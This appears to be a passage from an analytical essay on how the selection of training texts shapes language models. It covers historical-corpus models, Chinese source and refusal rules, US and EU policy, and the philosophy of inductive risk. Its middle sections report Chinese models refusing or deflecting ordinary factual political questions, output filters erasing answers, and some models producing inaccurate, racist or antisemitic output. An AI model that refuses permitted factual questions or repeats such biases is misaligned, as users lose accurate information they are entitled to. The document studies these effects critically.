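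|---|---|---|
| talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, large set of examples | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, small set of examples | 20.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 0.5% | 0.0% |

When an answer also had to give the right year, no model scored above 0.1% on events after its cutoff. These rates are low, but the test detects leaked knowledge only if the model can recall it. TypewriterLM missed about four fifths of the events from before its cutoff, so it could well miss most of the leaked ones too. TimeCapsule recalled so few events from any period that its score of zero is little evidence that its corpus contains no later text.

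Wrong dates in library catalogues caused some of the leaks. TypewriterLM gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, probably because its corpus included a later volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. The catalogue dated the whole series to 1882, its first year. An early version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced this leak to a congressional journal that began in 1789.

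Polish and Chinese corpora have both contained texts from after their cutoff years. Kocur (2026) estimates in *Wieszcz-XIX* that later writing from one source makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus for a Polish model with texts up to 1918. This writing includes a translation of Proust from the late 1930s, because the library had classified works by literary period and not by the date of translation. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) dated an early corpus of Chinese books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. The software read the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the corpus, but a later audit still found at least four books from after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

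Scanning can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that modern text-recognition models sometimes insert modern facts into old pages, so they used conventional software instead. That software also makes errors, and with the same amount of computation, a model trained on its raw output achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

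### Answers on medicine, race, empire and women

Few published results measure how these models answer questions on disputed subjects, and some of their best-known answers are charming and harmless. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) includes talkie's advice that a gentleman should call on a lady no more than once a fortnight in winter and once a month in summer. One of the manuals used to fine-tune talkie dates from 1859, so this may be the etiquette of a much earlier generation. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie's answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways.

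The evidence on medicine is mostly odd completions. Given the word "computer", TimeCapsule continued with a description of a right lung "enlarged and hypertrophied" and full of pus. Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret this as a historically plausible chain of associations, from calculation through statistics of births and deaths to disease. A simpler explanation is that the model had little information to work from and defaulted to common medical prose, since 7% of its documents are medical. In the nineteenth century a computer was a person who did calculations, so a model that captured the period well could have produced a sensible continuation.

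Grigorian and Yaghoobian also mapped how the model represents 50 words about civilisation and empire. "Progress" appeared close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in a modern model it appeared near "improvement", "invention" and "machine". This fits what historians know of British imperial writing. However, the researchers chose the words, and the two models differ in design as well as in training text, so the map is better as an illustration than as a measurement.

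The Chronologic benchmark shows why a single answer for a whole period can mislead. One of its questions is how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A colonial government report from 1882 credits Macaulay, while a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. Both texts predate Talkie's cutoff, but if its corpus contains many more British accounts than Indian ones, next-token training will favour the British view unless the prompt asks for another.

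Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model* reports that talkie can reproduce racist attitudes common in its sources, and Kocur warns that the Polish models produce antisemitic statements. The clearest figure on women comes from TimeCapsule's corpus rather than its answers, with masculine pronouns outnumbering feminine ones by five to one.

Conversations with these models can change what people believe about the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk with talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts on morally contested situations. People generally overestimate how moral earlier generations were, and talking with talkie reduced this tendency compared with talking to GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that such a conversation does not establish what people in 1930 believed. Claude's part in training talkie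 could also have affected the verdicts.

### Errors of fact and differences of value

Experts of the period made some claims that later evidence refuted. In 1873 Edward Clarke, a former Harvard professor of medicine, argued that hard study in adolescence damages women's reproductive health, but an 1885 survey of 705 women graduates found that they were about as healthy as other women. The 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* falsely claimed that Black people were mentally inferior because the joints in their skulls closed early. Both texts fall within TypewriterLM's dates, and a model trained on many like them would tend to repeat their errors.

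Other statements from the period express values that evidence alone can't refute. Someone could accept that study does women no harm and still think they should put motherhood first. Factual claims and value judgements often came together. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck on the grounds that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all feeble-minded. The evidence for this was poor, and the daughter later made her school's honour roll. But the court also held that the state may sterilise people for the public good, which most people today would reject even if the diagnosis had been right.

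The views a model learns from such texts were not necessarily held by everyone at the time. John Stuart Mill attacked the subjection of women in 1869, and the physician Elizabeth Garrett Anderson answered arguments like Clarke's in 1874. A model trained on a corpus that includes these critics can still give the majority's answer, because training favors views that appear more often. The date rule admits texts regardless of their conclusions, so it cannot correct this imbalance and can still give a model a strong normative stance.

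Even the best authorities of a period share its errors, and a model trained only on them has no later evidence to correct those errors. But by 1913 doctors also knew that vaccination prevents smallpox and that contaminated water spreads cholera. Past errors don't show that today's consensus is wrong on any particular point, so anyone who doubts a current medical claim still needs evidence about that claim.

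Scholars disagree about what to do with the prejudices in these models. Grigorian and Yaghoobian keep them on purpose, because a model without imperial assumptions would be useless for studying imperialism, but they don't recommend wide use of such models as chatbots. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, criticise talkie, which is open to the public. According to a summary in Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026), they argue that talkie's bigoted output appears as historical truth and that its makers refused to add guardrails. Guardrails would protect casual users, but they would also put more modern judgments into the model. A separate research version without guardrails would meet both concerns.

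### Which texts survived

These corpora also depend on which texts people printed, kept and scanned. Copyright law is one reason so many historical models stop around 1930. Underwood and colleagues note that usable English text is most plentiful for the century before then, because texts from before 1931 are readily available.

Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus comes from books in Harvard's library, and the corpus has no records from English-speaking regions outside the United States and Britain. Luo and colleagues also discarded Harvard books with a text-recognition score of 92 or lower. This rule concerns print quality, but it could remove more of some kinds of book than others. In TimeCapsule's corpus, 37% of the documents are parliamentary or legal. Grigorian and Yaghoobian acknowledge that working-class people, colonised people and knowledge passed on by word of mouth are underrepresented.

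The values of publishers, censors and librarians affected which texts were published and kept, but nobody assembled the surviving collection to give a language model a particular view of women or empire. Polay and colleagues object that talkie's makers took what was easily available in digitised collections, where white, male and elite voices dominate. They want the makers to release the training data and to design such models with historians and archivists. Levine and colleagues plan to add other languages, partly to widen the range of perspectives.

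Gaps in a corpus sometimes have trivial causes. The National Library in Warsaw has the best collection of Polish newspapers and magazines from the period, but its server blocked access to the scanned text when Kocur gathered texts in the summer of 2026, so the corpus has none of it. By November the public-domain text was available without a login.

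## Governments that prescribe or exclude sources

Governments also keep texts out of training data on purpose, whereas the newspapers in Warsaw were missing from Kocur's corpus because of a blocked server. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and to train on lawful data. A service that can shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it opens to the public. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

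### China's rules on training sources

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, turned these general duties into a procedure in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), kept most of the procedure and took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it, and companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft it.

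Before collecting text from a source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset, a developer has to check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer may not use the source. After collection, the developer samples the data again and applies the same limit. The developer then filters the data that passes, which should remove the remaining unlawful items.

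"Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means content with any of 29 listed risks. Eight concern socialist core values, nine concern discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven violate other people's rights, such as privacy. (The full list has 31 risks, including two for inaccurate or useless content in fields such as medicine.) The first group includes terrorism and pornography, which many countries restrict, but also harm to the "national image". Excluding text on that ground selects sources by their conclusions. A careful report that police mistreated prisoners could count against a website, while an equally careful report that they treated prisoners well would not.

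The 5% limit is hardest on specialist sources. If 200 of a general newspaper's 10,000 articles break the rules, the violation rate is 2%, so the developer can keep the newspaper and remove only those 200. If a human rights site has 1,000 articles and 200 of them break the rules, the rate is 20%, and the developer has to drop the whole site, including the 800 articles that break no rule.

The 2024 document also barred any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. On a plain reading, this ruled out the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The 2025 standard's section on training data omits that clause, so whether a corpus can include Wikipedia would now depend on sampling. Both texts require several sources for each language and a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign sources, but neither gives a ratio. Foreign sources include those from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

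To test the finished corpus, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. If 5% of a corpus broke the rules, it would pass the manual check only about once in 500 attempts. Disagreement about what harms the national image is probably a much bigger source of error than sampling.

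The tests also cover the model's answers. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be free of the listed risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample from a list of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample from a list it should answer. The list it should answer must include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so to pass, a model has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse to discuss it.

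The national standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, is listed as recommended, but it supports a registration process that companies can't avoid. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in a note to its translation of the standard that it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely. The regulator reported in 2025 that the company BaiChuan had stopped using "questionable data sources" and tightened its rules for collecting web pages.

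### A model built on Xi Jinping Thought

Those rules mostly exclude material, but in May 2024 a research institute under the CAC announced a language model built on officially chosen sources. Its core content was Xi Jinping Thought, the president's political philosophy, along with selected material on cyberspace that fits the government's narrative, according to Zhuang in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought*.

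Xi's doctrine was only part of the material. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* reports that the model used seven databases, six of them mostly about information technology. The institute built the model for internal use and was still testing it at the time of the announcement. It could answer questions, outline reports, summarise documents and translate between Chinese and English. News reports say the model was trained on the databases, but they could equally well be used for retrieval.

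According to the regulator's magazine, the "professionalism and authority of the corpus" guaranteed the quality of the output. As with Church documents, such a corpus can settle what the Party's position is, but not whether a policy works. The model is closed, so outsiders can't check its answers on either question.

### Filters, refusals and learned positions

A public model from China can give an unsatisfactory answer about politics for at least three reasons, only one of which is the choice of sources.

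| Cause | Typical sign | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | An error message, or an answer that disappears | Run the downloaded weights on another company's servers |
| Refusal training | An apology or a change of subject | Check whether the model gives the facts in another language |
| Source selection | A fluent answer that follows the official line | Train copies of one model on different texts |

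The signs overlap, because developers can also teach the official line through example answers in fine-tuning.

The largest differences between Chinese and foreign models are in refusals. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

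Pan and Xu tested whether censored training text alone could explain the refusals. They reasoned that if it could, the models should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese and American models were much closer on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. Pan and Xu stress that the study is observational, and ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its lower refusal rate.

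A high refusal rate can mean that a model is cautious about everything, so *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) is a useful check on this result because it also covered nonpolitical requests. Chinese models' extra refusals were somewhat more concentrated on political requests, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, the study did find that their refusals depended on the domestic political context, which general caution doesn't explain.

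Missing sources are a poor explanation for many refusals. Censored newspapers omit events, but they don't contain the apologies that AI assistants give when they refuse. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that six of eight models that answered sensitive questions factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked in Chinese, so those models had learned the facts. Chinese models also refused a question as mild as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more as the questions became more extreme.

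Some of the other failures come from filters outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers queried DeepSeek's API on 646 sensitive topics, it sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek's official app can interrupt or overwrite an answer. People who download the weights and run the model themselves avoid these filters, but the model still has whatever it learned in training.

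*R1dacted* (2025) studied that second kind of censorship in DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. The researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and tried them on V3, an earlier DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored them in similar ways but much less often. Later training may have made R1 stricter, but this comparison can't prove it. Because the researchers chose only prompts that R1 censored, almost any other model would censor fewer of them.

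Removing a model's refusals can reveal a political position that they had hidden. Developers have published "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek's R1 that no longer withhold answers. China Media Project's *DeepSeek's Democratic Deficit* (2025) reports that one such version, when asked about Taiwan, still answers that the island has been part of China "since ancient times".

### State-scripted news in the training data

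The clearest evidence that state media can teach a model such positions comes from an American model. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues took Llama 2, in its 13-billion-parameter size, which had seen little Chinese text. They gave separate copies further pretraining on three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
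- other articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates
- a random sample of other Chinese web pages

Every copy then had the same standard fine-tuning in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of a version without the extra pretraining.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two sets had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. No Chinese regulator had any control over this model, and as with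 the Wikipedia and Grokipedia copies of Qwen3, only the training text differed.

Scripted news is also common in the material that Western companies use. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, and found long passages shared with state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents. That is 1.64% of the total, but about 41 times the number of documents from the Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

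Commercial models show signs of having been trained on state-coordinated media. Given the first ten words, they could complete between 3% and 10% of phrases typical of such media. When GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Differences between Chinese and English writing could explain some of this. The Llama experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but nobody outside OpenAI can test this by retraining GPT-3.5 without it.

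Messing, a co-author, repeated some of the tests on newer models and found the same difference between languages. Of nine models compared, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. So a government can affect a foreign company's model without regulating the company. State outlets often publish without a paywall, which gives them an advantage with developers such as Ai2 that don't collect paywalled text.

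### R1 1776 and its new authority

In February 2025 Perplexity, a Californian AI search company, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions that China censors. The name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* describes how Perplexity trained R1 to give factual answers on topics that China censors. Human experts listed about 300 such topics. Perplexity built a classifier to recognise text about them in several languages and used it to find 40,000 suitable prompts, leaving out any that contained personal information. It then produced a factual answer to each prompt, with a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style, and trained the model on the prompts and answers. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*, Perplexity had trouble finding accurate, well-reasoned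 answers and did not disclose the sources of the ones it used.

Perplexity says in its model card for *R1 1776* that the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how likely a model was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. Perplexity also found that R1 1776 did about as well as the original model on standard reasoning benchmarks.

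These tests support a narrower claim than the one in the model card, because they measured evasion, and a model can answer directly and still be wrong. That may be why an outside test gave a less favorable result. For *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), China Media Project informally tested the free version on a few contentious topics and found more nuance on most of them in English but little change in Chinese. In Chinese, the model still gave the "since ancient times" answer about Taiwan and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. Neither answer is an evasion, so both might have scored well on Perplexity's measure.

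Taiwan also shows why a list of censored topics doesn't settle what the new answers should be. Whether the island has belonged to China since ancient times is a historical question, and historians usually answer that the Qing empire first annexed it in 1684. But an answer written to correct the history could easily also take a side on whether Taiwan should unite with the mainland, which is a question of value.

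R1 1776 replaced the authority of the Chinese state with that of Perplexity's experts and whatever sources they trusted. That may well be an improvement, especially on events that R1 would not discuss at all. But the Chinese state's position is public, while readers can't look up whose account of Xinjiang or Tiananmen R1 1776 gives them. Beijing's censors also indirectly influenced the new training set, because what they censored determined which 300 subjects needed correcting.

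### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence language models through its purchasing. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the models that federal agencies buy.

The first is truth-seeking. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second is ideological neutrality. A model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

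The word "intentionally" narrows the order considerably. If the left-leaning default of general models comes mostly from published English, as the evidence on quality filters suggests, then developers did not intend it and the order would not cover it. The exception for visible judgments also makes the order partly a disclosure rule, because a developer could keep a partisan instruction in a system prompt that users can read. As written, the order would cover conservative dogma too, but all its examples are of progressive bias.

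The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to write guidance. OMB issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) on 11 December, about three weeks late. New contracts for language models must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies, according to Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*.

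Agencies must obtain at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model (a model, system or data card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. They can also ask about training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters and bias test results. The order directs OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over model weights.

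The American rules therefore affect training data only indirectly. They don't require or ban any particular source, and they set no limit like China's 5%. A data card might describe the training texts in outline. A vendor whose model did badly on a test of political bias could also change its sources. Elbouanani and colleagues' experiment with the two encyclopedias suggests this could work, though the government would see only the new scores.

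Hickok (2026) criticises OMB's guidance for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. China's 2024 document also lets companies evaluate themselves, using test questions they wrote. OMB's guidance is still in force in late 2026. It will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director overrides its sunset clause (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

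### Who has to comply and who can object

The European Union requires companies to disclose their sources but doesn't choose them. Article 53 of its AI Act makes every provider of a general-purpose model publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

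| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Providers of public AI services | Companies that sell language models to federal agencies | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| Main target | Sources, outputs and refusals | Outputs, with some disclosure | Disclosure of sources |
| Possible penalty | No registration, a fine or closure | Loss of the contract | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

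A company that dislikes the principles in the American order can give up federal customers and sell the same model to everyone else. A federal contractor gets a reasonable period to fix a violation and can dispute a termination through the usual legal channels. The order still has some influence outside government, because a developer may find it easier to change one model for all its users than to maintain two. In China, by contrast, a company can't lawfully open some kinds of public service until it has registered them.

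China's standard gives users and copyright holders a way to complain to the provider, but it has no procedure for a publisher or author to contest an exclusion. The human rights site in the earlier example would probably never find out that a developer had sampled it, because the developer keeps the results in its own records.

The EU rule gives outsiders more information. Providers must summarize their training data using a European Commission template, naming large public datasets and describing other material, such as licensed, user and synthetic data. For text collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken (smaller companies can list fewer). The main purpose is to help copyright holders, but a reader could also use the list to see whether a model learned from Wikipedia, Grokipedia or a particular news site.

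The template has no field for how often the developer repeated each source, and a list of domains can miss text that has spread to other sites. Only 12% of the CulturaX documents that matched Chinese state-coordinated media came from a known government or news site, so a summary could list all of those sites and still omit the sources of most matching documents.

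## Is every choice of sources a choice of values?

The American order asks for ideologically neutral models, and Perplexity advertises R1 1776 as unbiased. Both assume that a developer could, at least in principle, choose texts without taking sides. Many critics think nobody can. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training a model on a set of texts moves it towards their stance.
2. On a disputed question, every training set gives the sides some proportion.
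3. Evidence alone does not fix the right proportion.
4. Whatever fixes it beyond the evidence includes values.

Therefore, selecting sources injects values.

The Wikipedia and Grokipedia copies of Qwen3 are good evidence for the first premise, provided it describes a tendency and not a law. (The short passages about animals often had the opposite effect on Llama.)

The second premise is almost a matter of arithmetic, because any set of texts on a question contains some share of each answer, whether or not anybody chose those shares. A curator could remove every text on the question, but the model would then answer from what it had learned about related subjects. Someone still has to decide what counts as a side. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked Americans whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights.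 They grouped people by which of each other's statements they agreed with and found six distinct viewpoints, although the question offered only two.

The fourth premise is too strong, because money, convenience and accident also affect what enters a corpus, as with the missing Warsaw newspapers. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) distinguishes between the values that motivate a choice, the values that could justify it, and the things people care about that the choice affects. No opinion about Poland motivated the gap in Kocur's corpus, but the gap still affects what the model can tell people about Polish history. Anyone who releases the model has to judge that it is good enough without the newspapers.

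Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises show that a curator relies on values when choosing texts, but not that the model's own normative stance changes. A curator might add warnings about a drug out of concern for patients, but the model may learn only that the drug is dangerous. Researchers have to test, as they did with the economics answers, whether its views on right and wrong also change.

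That leaves the third premise, which carries most of the weight.

### How much evidence is enough

The best-known support for this view comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner set aside some easier arguments, such as that scientists are only human or that they choose which problems to study, because opponents could reply that these facts are not part of the scientific method itself. He argued instead that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting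 a hypothesis.

Suppose a drug may cause liver damage, and the evidence gives a probability p that it does. A needless warning has a cost F, because some patients give up a drug that would have helped them. A missed warning has a cost M, because some patients damage their livers. On average, warning people costs (1 − p)F and staying silent costs pM, so a warning is worthwhile when

p > F / (F + M)

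If a missed warning is 19 times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose a different drug prevents strokes and its possible side effect is a mild rash. A needless warning might then be four times as bad as a missed one, which puts the threshold at 80%. If p is 20% for both drugs, the evidence is equally strong, but a sensible adviser would warn people about the liver damage and not about the rash, because the drugs differ in how bad a missed warning is compared with a needless one.

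A curator faces the same problem when mixing texts. If the mix matched the evidence, 20% of the relevant texts would warn of liver damage. A model that learned this share exactly and always gave its most probable answer would never warn anyone. To make the model give the warning, the curator would have to include it in most of the relevant texts, even though the drug is probably harmless.

Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument to choices that scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. For example, regulators setting limits for dioxin, a toxic pollutant, relied on a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of rat livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The third time, in 1990, seven pathologists working at the paper industry's request could not agree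 on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count. Counting every doubtful slide as healthy makes dioxin look safer and may put the public at risk, while counting them all as cancerous may burden industry with needless rules.

A curator who includes only one of those counts also adopts its way of handling doubtful slides, probably without knowing it. Magnus (2022), in *The scope of inductive risk*, argues that when people follow conventions without reflection, the values involved may be those of institutions or of people in the past. A developer who runs someone else's quality filter on its default settings is in a similar position.

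*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) also connects inductive risk to training data, but concedes that applying the argument to an algorithm's inferences takes "a stretch of the imagination". The argument applies more easily to source selection, because people decide which texts to use or which software will pick them.

### Reporting probabilities instead of verdicts

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. Doctors might want it for children and vets for pet monkeys. The same probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for the monkeys and too low for the children. No single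 verdict would suit both uses, but the doctor and the vet can each apply their own threshold to a reported probability.

Stating probabilities suits curators well, because they can't foresee who will ask their model about a drug or why. A curator could train the model to answer that there is about a 20% chance of liver damage, and let patients and doctors decide what to do. The answer itself has to include the probability. If a curator only adjusts how often the training texts say the drug causes liver damage, users see a confident yes or no without the probability.

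There is also a practical reason to separate estimating a risk from deciding how to act on it. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* (2025) warns that decisions may become skewed if scientists and policymakers both allow for social consequences. Suppose the evidence indicates a 4% chance of liver damage, and a doctor warns patients when the chance is 5% or higher. To be safe, a curator trains the model to report 10%. The doctor's threshold already allows for the harm of failing to warn, so caution is counted twice. The doctor now warns patients, even though the warning does more harm than good by the doctor's own standard.

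Rudner had anticipated the idea that scientists could report only probabilities. He objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept those hypotheses either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation.

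Most of the text available to curators is like those textbooks, so they would have to write or generate a great deal of new material. Somebody would also have to estimate thousands of probabilities, many of which depend on earlier choices like the reading of the rat livers. Users also often want advice. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right about Rudner's original argument but that scientists who advise policymakers still have to make value judgments, for practical reasons. A chatbot that people ask whether to take a pill tonight is closer to an adviser than to a laboratory. Philosophers still disagree, and Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, offers new reasons to aim for value-free science. Jeffrey's approach can at least let a curator leave many value judgments to the people who will live with the results.

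### Truth as a value of its own kind

The most serious objection to the argument is that it treats all values alike. Suppose a curator prefers sources whose past claims most often turned out to be right. That choice expresses a value, truth, but wanting to know what is true is very different from wanting lower taxes or higher church attendance. Philosophers call accuracy, consistency and similar aims epistemic values. As Douglas notes, people who defend "value-free" science usually mean science free of non-epistemic values. If truth is the only value behind the selection, the fourth premise is correct but harmless.

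Some philosophers reply that nobody can cleanly separate the two kinds. Sterkenburg discusses Johnson's version of this reply, which draws on Longino's work. For example, agreement with accepted theories sounds like a purely epistemic virtue, but preferring sources that have it will keep women overlooked if the accepted theories overlook them. Sterkenburg thinks Johnson's argument is too quick, because machine learning does have reasons that concern only accuracy, including mathematical results about when a trained model will do well on new data. He also finds that applying these reasons always involves further choices, such as picking a measure of error because it is easy to compute.

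Ranking sources by track record also involves values, because somebody has to decide how much each kind of error matters. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 drugs are dangerous. One source calls all 1,000 safe, so it is right 98% of the time. Another flags all 20 dangerous drugs but also 60 safe ones, so it is right 94% of the time. A simple count of correct answers favours the source that misses every danger. If a missed danger counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, as in the liver example, the first source's errors total 20 × 19 = 380 and the second's total only 60, so the second source ranks higher.

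That is a value judgment about patients, but a socialist and a libertarian would probably make the same one. The objection therefore shows that choosing sources isn't always a hidden political or religious choice, though it can still involve values other than truth. The objection also doesn't help with purely moral questions, because no later event will show that a moral claim was true.

Letting values influence the choice of sources doesn't make the choice arbitrary. Douglas argues that values help determine how much evidence is enough, but they cannot replace evidence, and wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to believe it. Early in the pandemic, a doctor could have argued for trying ivermectin on weak evidence because it is cheap and fairly safe at normal doses. That argument was about what to do under uncertainty and didn't support the claim that ivermectin works. Large trials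 later removed most of the uncertainty.

Some selections of sources are worse than others by any standard. A curator who drops the unfavourable studies of a herb misleads everyone who relies on the model, including people who share the curator's values.

### Four hard examples

Choosing a drug dosage table depends on contested values about as little as any choice a curator makes. The usual limit for paracetamol in healthy adults is 4 grams a day, and no political or religious outlook gives a reason to prefer a table that lists 40. Douglas accepts that when there is almost no chance of error, weighing the consequences of error adds little. But values can affect how people produce the table. Johnson's example is a sleeping drug whose trials failed to allow for differences between men's and women's metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. In 2013 the US regulator cut the recommended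 dose of zolpidem, a common sleeping drug, from 10 milligrams to 5 for women. Better evidence about women corrected the problem, and a curator with both the old and new tables has no reason to give them equal weight.

Vaccine schedules depend more on values because they are recommendations. The United States has recommended the chickenpox vaccine for all children since the 1990s, but Britain added it to its routine schedule only in 2026. British advisers had doubted that it was worth the cost and feared that less chickenpox among children would mean more shingles among adults. Later evidence could test the forecast about shingles, but weighing children's illness against adults', and both against money, required a value judgment. A model trained only on American schedules would learn one country's combined answer to these questions. None of this gives a curator a reason to include the factual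 claim that vaccines cause autism, which large studies have refuted.

Japanese soldiers killed great numbers of prisoners and civilians in the Nanjing massacre of 1937 and 1938. Diaries, burial records and testimony from several countries establish this beyond reasonable doubt, so a corpus that gave half its space to writers who deny it would be bad on the evidence alone. The death toll is less certain. Historians' estimates range from about 40,000 to more than 200,000, and China's official figure is 300,000. Part of the disagreement is about evidence, and part is about how large an area to count and whether to include captured soldiers. A curator can handle this by keeping texts that explain what each figure covers. But the curator has to use judgment to decide how much of the corpus should be survivors' testimony and how much military history, because historical evidence can't settle that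 question.

The argument applies fully to the morality of abortion. Facts matter here too, such as how risky the procedure is and when a fetus can feel pain, but people who agree on all of them can still disagree about whether a fetus has a right to life. A curator could divide the texts equally, or 60 to 40 in favour of legal abortion to roughly match American polls, or use only Catholic teaching. Evidence can't show which of these is right. A curator can still improve the selection by dropping texts on either side that misstate the medical facts or caricature the opposing view.

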